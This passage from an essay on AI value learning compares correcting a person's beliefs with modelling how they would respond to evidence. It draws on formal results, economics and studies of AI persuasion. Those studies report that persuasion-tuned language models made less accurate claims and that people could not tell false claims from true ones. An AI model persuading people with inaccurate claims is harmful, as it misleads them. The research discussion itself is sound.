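The map may divide a new state between several old ones, and the agent then averages their utilities. To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction and tries to make each model imitate the other. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also agree about what the agent will sense.

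De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of his program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. So the agent should still go to the right-hand end, which is what most people would say.

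The result is less obvious for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions. This was both third from the left and second from the right, which are different places in the longer corridor. De Blanc's map gives full value to the position second from the right and about half to the one third from the left. That seems reasonable, but the original goal didn't favour either one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and it would take too much computation for large ones.

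If God makes no observable difference, translating Agnes's value with de Blanc's criterion has the same effect as dropping it. A small version of her model has two states, God pleased (worth 10) and God displeased (worth 0). Praying always leads to the first and not praying to the second, but she senses no difference between them. The corrected model has only one state. If q is the share of this state that the map assigns to "pleased", the criterion means minimising −2 log q − 2 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½. The single state is therefore worth 5 whether or not she prays, so she has no reason to do either.

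The outcome changes if Agnes's model ties God's pleasure to something visible, so that God is pleased exactly when she has fed a hungry neighbour. The corrected model then also has two states, one where the neighbour is fed and one where the neighbour is hungry. These match the old states one to one, so the full value of 10 passes to feeding the neighbour. Many people would welcome this result, but Agnes might say it misses the point, because she fed the neighbour for God's sake.

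De Blanc ends by observing that people go through such crises too, and that it would help to know how they reinterpret their values. This suggests a third approach, which is to ask how Agnes herself would rebuild her values if she lost her faith. She might keep the charity and give up the prayers, keep both out of habit and affection, or conclude that nothing matters. This approach respects her own way of thinking more than the other two. But it is response modelling, and her answer might depend on whether she lost her faith through an argument, a scandal or a bereavement. And if no evidence would shake her faith, the AI would have to insert the disbelief before asking the question.

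### Two Freds who always choose alike

So far the AI has known what Fred, Ruth and Agnes believe and value. But it has to learn this, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot do so from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents everything the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations, including false beliefs. Together, p and R produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The AI knows π perfectly and has to infer p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any policy if the AI can choose any planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner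 produces π whatever R is.

A less extreme example uses the Fred who follows Bayes' rule. His credence that the diamond is in box A falls from 95 per cent to 16 per cent after one scan. The table gives two accounts of him. In the first, he wants the diamond and picks the option with the highest expected utility. In the second, he wants to avoid the diamond but plans so badly that he always picks the option with the lowest expected utility.

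| | Wants the diamond, plans well | Wants to avoid it, plans backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of diamond, empty box | 10, 0 | −10, 0 |
| Expected utility of A and B before a scan | 9.5 and 0.5 | −9.5 and −0.5 |
| Asks for | A | A |
| Expected utility of A and B after one scan | 1.6 and 8.4 | −1.6 and −8.4 |
| Asks for | B | B |
| Box that serves his values on correct beliefs | B | A |

The two Freds will make the same choice whatever their options and credences, because reversing the sign of every utility turns the highest into the lowest. No experiment on Fred's choices can therefore distinguish them. Watching him complain about an empty box doesn't help either, since the second Fred might also complain when he gets what he wants. Yet if the diamond is in B, belief substitution gives the first Fred box B and the second Fred box A.

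Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude the second account, even though it is absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A programmer can turn the first Fred into the second just by adding two minus signs, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

Some even stranger accounts are among the simplest of all. Any description of Fred must at least contain enough to generate his behaviour, and these accounts add almost nothing to that:

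- Fred values nothing and acts out of pure habit.
- Fred values doing exactly what he does, and he does it perfectly.
- Fred values doing anything other than what he does, and he fails every time.

Belief substitution would fail under any of these three accounts. Under the first, the AI has no values to serve. Under the second, Fred makes no mistakes for the AI to correct, so it gives him whatever he asks for. Under the third, it gives him the opposite of what he asks for.

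Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the account we would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to define what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. Their claim that this account is more complicated is a conjecture supported by examples. The results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the correct account of Fred is a single character.

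This kind of ambiguity is usually harmless in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, notes that if two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either one. But for an AI that serves people, it matters which account of Fred it uses, because the two accounts lead it to choose different boxes.

People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and think an AI will need some too. For example, assuming that people usually try to get what they want would rule out the backwards Fred. Looking inside Fred's head might also help, but the AI would still need an assumption about which brain activity counts as a belief and which as a wish. A commenter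 under Wei Dai's post similarly argues that the physical description of the world contains no preferences, so someone always has to interpret it as containing them.

Even under sensible assumptions, the line between beliefs and values can be unclear. Another commenter in the same discussion considers treating a person's prior as a measure of how much they care about different possible worlds. The AI could then still fix errors of calculation, but it might have to preserve the prior as part of the person's values. For example, Agnes might think God very probably exists and care moderately about doing his will, so that church is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Or she might think God probably doesn't exist but care enormously about how she would have lived if he did, so that church is worth 0.09 × 100 = 9. She goes to church either way. If the AI replaces her credence with 0.05, church is worth 0.5 in the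 first case and 5 in the second, so the first Agnes should stay in bed and the second should go. The AI might be able to tell the two apart by showing them the same evidence, but only if it assumes something about how they update.

### The inner rational agent

Like Harsanyi, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a form of belief substitution. They would infer a person's beliefs from the bets the person accepts and compare those beliefs with how often the events really occur. If the two differ, the person has revealed a mistake, and the economist works out what they would have chosen with correct beliefs. The method assumes that people prefer more money to less and a better chance of a good outcome to a worse one. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and they rule out the backwards Fred.

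Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the family of methods this one belongs to. These methods treat people's inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without the errors. Infante and colleagues argue that this pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts what the agent wants and which the economist tries to see through. They object that nobody has explained how the inner agent thinks, or why it should have consistent preferences.

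In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others first received the mug as a gift and then named a price for selling it back. Their median was $7.12. Neither group was wrong about the mug, though the difference looks irrational because both groups would leave with either a mug or some money. An AI that corrected all their beliefs would still have two valuations and no way to choose between them.

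Even perfect reasoning might not settle what a person prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has all the information there is and unlimited intelligence, memory, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

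This limits belief substitution more than it refutes it. Infante and colleagues accept that when energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, it is reasonable to call buying from the more expensive one a mistake. Fred's choice of box A and Ron's choice of the wrong medicine are mistakes of the same sort. The AI needs only Fred's utility for a diamond, and there is good reason to think he has such a utility. It doesn't have to assume that there is a rational agent inside him. Belief substitution has trouble when correcting every factual error would still leave a choice open, as it may for Ruth and her community.

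Other philosophers and economists disagree about how damaging the criticism is. Thoma (2020) calls it powerful in a discussion of Sugden's later book. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions all three claims he identifies in it: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people choose rather than satisfy such preferences. Hausman had recommended purifying preferences, although Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because, according to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022), the approach's supporters share the idea of a corrected version of people's actual preferences but have no explicit consensus beyond that.

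### Response modelling and the choice of inputs

Response modelling seems to avoid all this. The AI predicts what Fred will say after he sees the scans, and it doesn't need to label anything in his mind as a belief or a value. The two Freds in the table give the same answer in every situation, so it makes no difference which is real. Armstrong and Mindermann show that predicting people perfectly isn't enough to find their values, but it is enough for response modelling.

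This is an advantage, but response modelling still needs its filter on inputs. The filter should admit the scans but not a bribe or a blow to the head, though either might change Fred's answer just as reliably. The natural explanation is that the scans give Fred information about the diamond, while the other two change what he says or wants without informing him. That explanation relies on the distinction between beliefs and values, so the AI still needs the distinction, but now to sort inputs rather than the contents of Fred's head.

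Everyone classifies the effect of a blow to the head the same way, but the effect of hunger is less clear. In a 1998 field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy when choosing in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. Suppose an AI uses a model of one of these workers to decide what to order. It has to run the model at some time of day. Late afternoon is the better time if hunger helps people appreciate what a snack will be worth to them, and just after lunch is better if hunger distorts their judgement. The worker knows the same facts about apples and Mars bars at both times, so more evidence won't settle whether hunger helps or distorts.

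Joe's cafeteria raises the same difficulty as the films about Los Angeles. Something has to be at the front of the counter when the AI queries the model about what Joe would like, and also when anyone measures Joe's utilities for belief substitution.

Still, belief substitution needs a line between beliefs and values throughout the mind, even in wishes like Agnes's that no one knows how to divide, while response modelling needs one only for the inputs. People would agree about many inputs, such as scans and bribes. They could also read a list of the inputs the AI gave the model, which would be much easier than checking a utility function for a whole person. They would see from the list that the person was modelled as hungry when choosing the Mars bar, but they would have to decide for themselves whether that should count against the choice.

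## How far real people's reactions depart from correct belief

The sluggish Fred is a made-up example, but researchers can measure how far real people fall short of correct belief by showing them corrections or arguments and then asking what they think. If people usually reached correct beliefs and adjusted their wishes to match, an AI could use either operation and get much the same result. In most of the experiments, people's beliefs move towards what the evidence supports but stop well short of it, and their wider attitudes often don't change.

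### Corrections and the backfire effect

Response modelling would do worst with someone who becomes more certain of a false belief on seeing evidence against it. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. Researchers call this reaction the backfire effect. If it were common, every scan the AI added to its model of Fred would push him further from the belief that belief substitution would give him.

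In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2018) looked for this effect in five experiments with about 10,100 people and 52 issues, and found no cases. They told Poynter (2016), while the work was under way, that people across the political spectrum had moved "at least some of the way" towards the facts. People were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. So political loyalty seems to affect how far people move more than the direction. In this respect they resemble the sluggish Fred, who is helped by more evidence, but slowly.

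It is harder to say how far corrections move people toward correct belief. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of corrections to misinformation about science. They subtracted the misinformation's remaining influence from each correction's effect, so a score of zero means the two were equal. The average score was 0.11 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. They concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

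Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as success. A correction that removes about half of a false belief has worked, in the sense that people are better informed. But response modelling would produce a model of someone who still half believes the claim, while belief substitution would produce a model of someone who doesn't believe it at all.

### Conversations with believers in conspiracy theories

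People who believe conspiracy theories resemble the Fred who suspects forgery, since a powerful enough conspiracy could have faked the evidence against it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then argued with each participant about that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

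In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. This was a reduction of about 20 per cent. Both ten days and two months later, belief among participants in the first experiment had not changed significantly from its level right after the conversation. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and the other as misleading.

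*Science*, which published the paper, later issued a warning about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The more precise figures here come from the original analysis, so they may be slightly off. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

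Later experiments tested the effect under different conditions. *Just the facts* changed key features of the conversation across eight groups totaling 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which had 955 participants, belief fell even when people thought the AI was human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes conversations in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when there was little established evidence for the AI to use. New Atlas reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that a second experiment followed the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Across these two experiments, which had 1,514 participants in total, the chatbot could also counter the new theories.

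A less favourable result comes from an experiment described in a report republished by Brewminate. People softened their conspiracy beliefs after reflecting on them, whether or not they also talked to a chatbot, so reflection alone may cause some of the change. It can't explain much of what Costello and colleagues found, because their control group also wrote down their theory and their reasons for it, and that group's belief fell by only about 1 per cent in the first experiment and 3 per cent in the second.

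Suppose someone starts at 80 on the scale, and treat the rating as a credence. A 20 per cent reduction leaves them at 64. If response modelling stops after one conversation, the modelled person still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. Belief substitution sets their credence close to zero, so the two results differ by more than 60 points. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale. For the rest, response modelling would still return a wish based on the theory.

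A fall from 80 to 64 per cent lowers the odds from 4:1 to about 1.8:1, so the conversation had the same effect as evidence against the belief with a likelihood ratio of about 2.25. The first scan had a similar effect on the Fred who suspects forgery, but later scans hardly moved him, while the sluggish Fred kept changing his belief. If each further conversation moved the believer by the same factor, their credence would be 44 per cent after the second and about 6 per cent after the fifth, and the two operations would soon lead to the same choice in most cases.

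Costello and colleagues tested only one conversation per person, so their results fit both kinds of Fred. People who trusted institutions and AI more were easier to persuade, as one would expect if distrust of the source made the others harder to persuade. But even people with very little trust in AI moved by roughly 10 points, and those who rated the theory as most important to their view of the world moved by about 6. The participants probably included both kinds of people, but we can't tell how many of each from an average.

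Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, points out that most participants still believed their theory after talking to the chatbot. He also thinks the psychological needs that led them to it remain. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves you hungry after you eat it. If he is right, belief substitution would remove the theory from the AI's calculation but leave those needs among the person's utilities. The AI might then have to find another way to satisfy, say, a wish to feel in control.

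### Corrected beliefs and unchanged attitudes

People can also accept a correction without changing what they want. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested this in two studies during the 2016 American presidential campaign. They showed people fact-checks of misleading claims Trump made in his convention speech and in a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably people viewed him.

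Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported a similar pattern for immigration in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019). Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In seven survey experiments over eleven years, the researchers gave people the correct figures. Participants lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

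Response modelling returns the unchanged attitude in both cases. The result of belief substitution depends on what the AI thinks the attitude was based on. Suppose a voter says she wants less immigration because immigrants already make up a third of the population. If the AI accepts that this is her reason, it corrects the figure, recalculates, and may conclude that she no longer wants less immigration. The participants in these experiments mostly kept their preferences, so the two operations could give opposite results for her.

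But the AI would probably be wrong to take her at her word. Hopkins and his colleagues suggest that people's attitudes may lead them to overestimate the number of immigrants, rather than the reverse. If so, her wish never depended on the figure, so correcting it should leave the wish unchanged, and the two operations give the same result. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, the AI would have recorded an Impact term that wasn't there. Similarly, a Trump supporter who accepts that Trump exaggerated about crime may have assumed all along that politicians exaggerate. One more example would then be weak evidence about whether to vote for him, so an unchanged attitude wouldn't be a sign of bad reasoning.

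Alternatively, the belief may have supported the attitude, but people kept the attitude after the correction out of loyalty or because they quickly found another reason for it. Belief substitution would then give an answer that response modelling misses. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, because they measured only the belief and the attitude, and both explanations predict that the belief changes while the attitude doesn't.

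Attitudes sometimes follow beliefs. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,224 people in which an AI's arguments reduced belief in the theories. Participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably. Thinking that a group is plotting against you is a direct reason to dislike it, whereas the number of immigrants in a country isn't by itself a reason to dislike them. An AI might therefore learn which beliefs an attitude depends on by correcting one belief at a time, in the person or in a model of them, and seeing what else changes.

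### Persuasion by true and false claims

In the experiments so far, the persuaders argued for true claims. For response modelling, it matters just as much whether people would have been persuaded as much by false ones.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. The set of 707 issues was politically balanced. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its position compared with a control group.

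Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, which included telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In general, the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

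The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. The falsehoods may have been a side effect of generating more claims. It is mildly reassuring that lying didn't seem to help, but this doesn't show that people can tell when an AI is lying.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked at that ability more directly by comparing AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, in text conversations about ten British policy proposals. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who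 had received extra coaching.

The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups in the study, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

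One result in the conspiracy experiments, however, suggests that people may resist arguments against true beliefs. About 1 per cent of participants had named a theory that was true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the AI did not reduce their belief. But this group was very small, and the AI may have argued less well against something it had been trained on as fact. Costello and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI can argue for false claims as effectively as for true ones. The more recent experiments suggest that if it can, people's reactions provide little protection.

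No one knows what belief substitution would return for these policy questions, because participants' opinions depend on their values as well as on facts, and the researchers didn't work out what each person would think with correct beliefs. But we can estimate how much response modelling depends on its inputs. If another AI had argued the opposite side and moved people just as far, the average participant would have ended up about 19 points from where the first AI left them, regardless of which side is right.

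A designer might try to prevent this by letting only true claims into the model. That would keep out invented statistics, but the selection of claims could still be one-sided. An AI could give the modelled person 37 true claims for a policy and 12 against it, and the results from 2026 suggest that the person would often side with the longer list. Giving each side the same number of claims would be unfair if one side had more good arguments. Someone would have to judge how strong the arguments are, which response modelling was supposed to leave to the person.

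The designer would also have to decide how fast the modelled person receives the arguments. In the 2026 study, slowing the AI down and shortening its messages reduced its effect by 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. If so, a slower presentation is closer to what defenders of response modelling want, because more of the result comes from the person's own thinking. Belief substitution doesn't require this decision, since the AI weighs the evidence before it inserts any beliefs.

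### From minutes of argument to years of thought

The result of response modelling also depends on how long a change of mind lasts. The table compares how much of the immediate effect remained when researchers contacted people again.

| Conversations | Time since conversation | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI on conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | No significant loss |
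| AI on political issues, 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI on political issues, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders on political issues, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 5%, too small to detect |

In the 2026 study, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9. The studies asked different people about different things, so the comparison is loose. People may find it hard to return to a specific factual claim once they have seen what is wrong with it, whereas they keep hearing new arguments about policy. This is only a guess, but it would favor an AI that substitutes correct beliefs about facts and models everything else.

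Because the effect of the arguments fades, response modelling has to specify when the AI reads off the modelled person's opinion. If the AI does so right after the arguments, it will act on a view that the person would mostly have lost by the following year. If it waits, it will get something close to their original opinion. The later answer is more stable, but people may return to an old opinion because they have thought better of the new one or because they have forgotten the arguments, and a survey ten months later doesn't distinguish the two. Under belief substitution, the correct credences don't fade, because the AI keeps them in place.

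Persuasion's effects on what people do can fade, as can its effects on what they say. In another part of the 2026 study, participants talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the fundraisers. About four and a half months later, when participants made a new decision, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

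These experiments involve minutes of argument, and the longest follow-up is ten months, whereas Yudkowsky imagined people growing up for another fifty years. Participants were mostly paid volunteers in online surveys, who had little reason to keep thinking about the question afterward. The conspiracy believer's 60-point gap was measured after eight minutes, so it isn't an estimate of how far an extrapolated person would be from the truth.

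A longer process could narrow the gap, because people could check claims for themselves, discuss them with others and find out which of their sources had misled them, which they can't do in a short chat. But if people can't tell true claims from false ones, more time could also give them more chances to be misled, and after fifty years their opinions might depend on who had supplied the most arguments. An AI that modelled such a process would have to predict reactions that no experiment has observed. It could test its model of Fred against what he says after three scans, but not against what he would say after fifty years.

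## What each choice does to the resulting values

In the experiments, people usually moved part of the way from a false belief to a correct one. Whether that is enough to change what they want depends on what the belief supports. A person may call off a bet after a tiny correction but keep a wish after losing most of their confidence in the belief behind it.

### Four people under both operations

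Consider four invented people:

- Martin wants the state to enforce his church's doctrine, because he believes that unbelievers go to hell.
- Judith wants her savings to maintain a shrine, because she believes that its relic heals the sick. She also considers it a virtue never to revise her faith.
- Leo believes that another driver caused the crash that killed his brother. In fact Leo caused it, and the truth would drive him to despair.
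- Helen wants nobody to drain the marsh beside her village, because she believes that her ancestors' spirits live there. If she stopped believing this, she would still want to keep the marsh, but for a new reason.

Suppose there is no hell, the relic heals nobody, and no spirits live in the marsh. The table shows the wish each operation returns.

| | Wish today | Belief substitution | Response modelling |
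|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Enforce the doctrine | Leave unbelievers alone | Enforce the doctrine |
| Judith | Pay for the shrine | Pay for a clinic, unless keeping faith matters more to her | Pay for the shrine |
| Leo | Teach sailing and sue the other driver | Teach sailing and drop the lawsuit | Give up both |
| Helen | Keep the marsh | Keep it if it serves something she already values | Keep the marsh |

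Suppose Martin values saving a soul at 100 and the coercion this requires at −2, since he takes no pleasure in it. His credence that enforcement will save a given unbeliever is 0.8, so enforcement is worth 0.8 × 100 − 2 = 78 to him. If argument lowered his credence by a fifth, the average drop among the conspiracy believers, enforcement would still be worth 62. He would change his mind only if his credence fell below 2 per cent. So response modelling will probably return his present wish even if he is as open to argument as most people.

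Belief substitution sets Martin's credence close to zero, but that may not be low enough to change what he wants. At a credence of 1 per cent, enforcement is worth −1 and he would leave unbelievers alone, but at 3 per cent it is worth 1 and he would still want it. If he values a soul infinitely, he will want enforcement at any credence above zero, and an AI that reasons by probability theory can rarely justify a credence of exactly zero. A commenter on LessWrong also notes that some believers want to convert others because their faith commands it, not to save anyone from hell. Correcting such a person's belief about hell would not change that desire, and the AI would be left with a value about something that does not exist.

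Judith expects the relic to heal more people than a clinic would, so she values the relic's healing at 10 and the clinic's at 8. The shrine also lets her keep faith, which she values for its own sake. Once the AI corrects her belief about the relic, keeping faith is her only remaining reason to choose the shrine, so she should pay for the clinic unless she values keeping faith at more than 8. The sluggish Fred doesn't care about his sluggishness, but Judith prizes her resistance to evidence, so the AI can't dismiss it as a flaw in her reasoning.

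It is also unclear what keeping faith means in a calculation where Judith has lost hers. The AI could decide that the Judith in its calculation has already failed to keep faith, so that goal no longer counts in favour of the shrine. Or it could take into account that the real Judith will go on believing and would see the clinic as a betrayal. The second view seems closer to what she cares about. Response modelling avoids the question because the modelled Judith hears the laboratory's findings, refuses to believe them and asks for the shrine.

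Leo plans to spend his retirement pursuing a lawsuit and teaching children to sail, and only the lawsuit depends on his false belief. Belief substitution drops the lawsuit and keeps the sailing, because a fact about the crash doesn't change how much he values teaching children to sail. Under response modelling, the AI simulates telling Leo the truth, and the simulated Leo loses interest in everything. If the AI acted on this, it would cancel the real Leo's sailing lessons because of a fact he has never heard, even though he is content. The same would happen if the AI inserted the correct belief into a model of his whole mind and kept running it, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2004.

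The AI could instead ask the informed Leo what he wants for the Leo who doesn't know. He might answer that the AI should let the other Leo sail and never tell him. But despair can distort his advice as well as his wishes, so he might instead say that the other Leo deserves no happiness.

Under belief substitution, Helen still wants to keep the marsh only if her new reason comes from a value she already has. Suppose she doesn't know that the marsh protects her village from floods. She already wants a dry house, so when the AI corrects all her beliefs, she still wants to keep the marsh. Now suppose there is no flood risk, but after losing her belief she would read about the marsh for months and come to love its birds. Belief substitution misses this new value and leaves her with no objection to draining the marsh.

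Response modelling returns the same wish in both cases. But an AI that records only Helen's answer can't tell whether she has discovered a reason or is making an excuse to keep her old opinion. Her reason also affects what she will want later. If engineers build a flood barrier, Helen will still want to keep the marsh if she loves the birds, but not if she cares only about floods.

### Values that nobody holds

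In 2012 two LessWrong commenters, DanArmak and gRR, argued about people like Martin and Judith under the post "Holden's Objection 1: Friendliness is dangerous". DanArmak pointed out that many people sincerely hope for the end of the world because they believe in a prophecy or an afterlife. They have often heard the arguments against these beliefs, which they work hard to protect. DanArmak argued that if an AI acted on what such people would want with better knowledge, they would have to live in a world built for values they never held. Nobody else would hold those values either, so it was hard to see whom the AI would be serving.

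gRR answered that the AI would not change anyone's mind. It would correct only its own model of their values, and then act on the corrected version. For gRR these corrected values are the true ones, and people's present values are approximations to them, sometimes very bad ones. gRR used a version of Fred's problem in which someone asks for a blue box but the diamond is in a red one. Giving them the red box would hardly make them suffer.

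DanArmak eventually conceded the point about boxes, because people want a box only for what is in it. But that reason doesn't apply to Judith, who wants to keep her faith for its own sake.

They also disagreed about timing. gRR suggested that the AI could let the person take the blue box, persuade them that they really want the red one, and only then hand it over. DanArmak replied that people who value not changing their beliefs might never be persuaded, so an AI that waited for them might never act. If it instead followed their values as they changed, it would just be serving whatever values they had at the time. gRR thought the extrapolated values would determine the best speed, but admitted that this was speculation and that the burden of proof lay with whoever defined CEV.

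gRR was willing to ignore the preferences about the actual world of people who could never accept the truth. The AI could make these people happy in a simulation, or do whatever everyone else's extrapolated wishes recommended. gRR doubted that any such people exist, but DanArmak objected that gRR had given no evidence that they were even a minority.

The experiments give each of them some support. Even people who called a conspiracy theory central to their worldview moved slightly away from it on average, so people who are completely closed to evidence may be rare. But most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and anyone with as much at stake as Martin would need to move much further than they did.

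gRR's position also combines the two operations in a way that is hard to defend. Correcting the AI's model of someone's values sounds like belief substitution, which can be done for anybody, because the AI inserts the belief without having to persuade them. Judith would then have no reason to be left out. Truth can fail to reach a person only under response modelling, and there the AI would have an answer for her, namely the shrine. Leaving her out is necessary only if the AI insists on persuading her and then refuses to accept her reply.

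DanArmak's argument also has a weakness, because it treats suffering as roughly the same as failing to achieve one's values. Ron could recover from pneumonia on a medicine he didn't ask for and feel perfectly well. The argument works better for Martin, who would see unbelievers going unpunished every day and think each of them was lost.

As a fallback, gRR proposed that the AI act only on wishes found in everyone's extrapolated values, and otherwise interfere as little as possible. DanArmak thought this would leave the AI with almost nothing to do. Both assumed that if everyone agreed on something, the AI could safely act on it.

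### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists call a similar assumption the Pareto principle: if every member of society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that people can prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. He calls this spurious unanimity and thinks it gives an observer no reason to adopt the shared preference.

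In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge only to make things a little more convenient, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. An international organisation will build the bridge as soon as the people agree. He thinks the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

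Under the formula for Fred's choice between the boxes, two people can both vote for box A for opposite reasons. One wants the diamond and thinks it is in A, while the other wants to avoid the diamond and thinks it is in B. Mongin uses the same algebra to prove that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people have different credences and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they will agree for opposite reasons.

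Correct beliefs remove both the disagreements and the agreements that rest on factual mistakes. This complicates Yudkowsky's expectation that knowing more would make people's wishes more coherent. If foreign businesses really would flood in, belief substitution would turn everyone who loves the old way of life against the bridge. Response modelling would keep the agreement as long as the evidence failed to convince them, and the AI might then build a bridge that half the country would hate.

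### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0. Each believes he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so the duel's expected value to him is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and both men want to fight.

If p is a man's credence that he will win, he wants the duel when p − 5(1 − p) is above zero, which is when p is above 5/6, or 83.3 per cent. The two men's chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, so no single probability can make the duel good for both.

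| Beliefs | Value of duel to Smith | Value of duel to Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives himself 85% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Each gives himself 84% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Each gives himself 83% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Both give Smith 50% | −2 | −2 |
| Both give Smith 90% | 0.40 | −4.40 |

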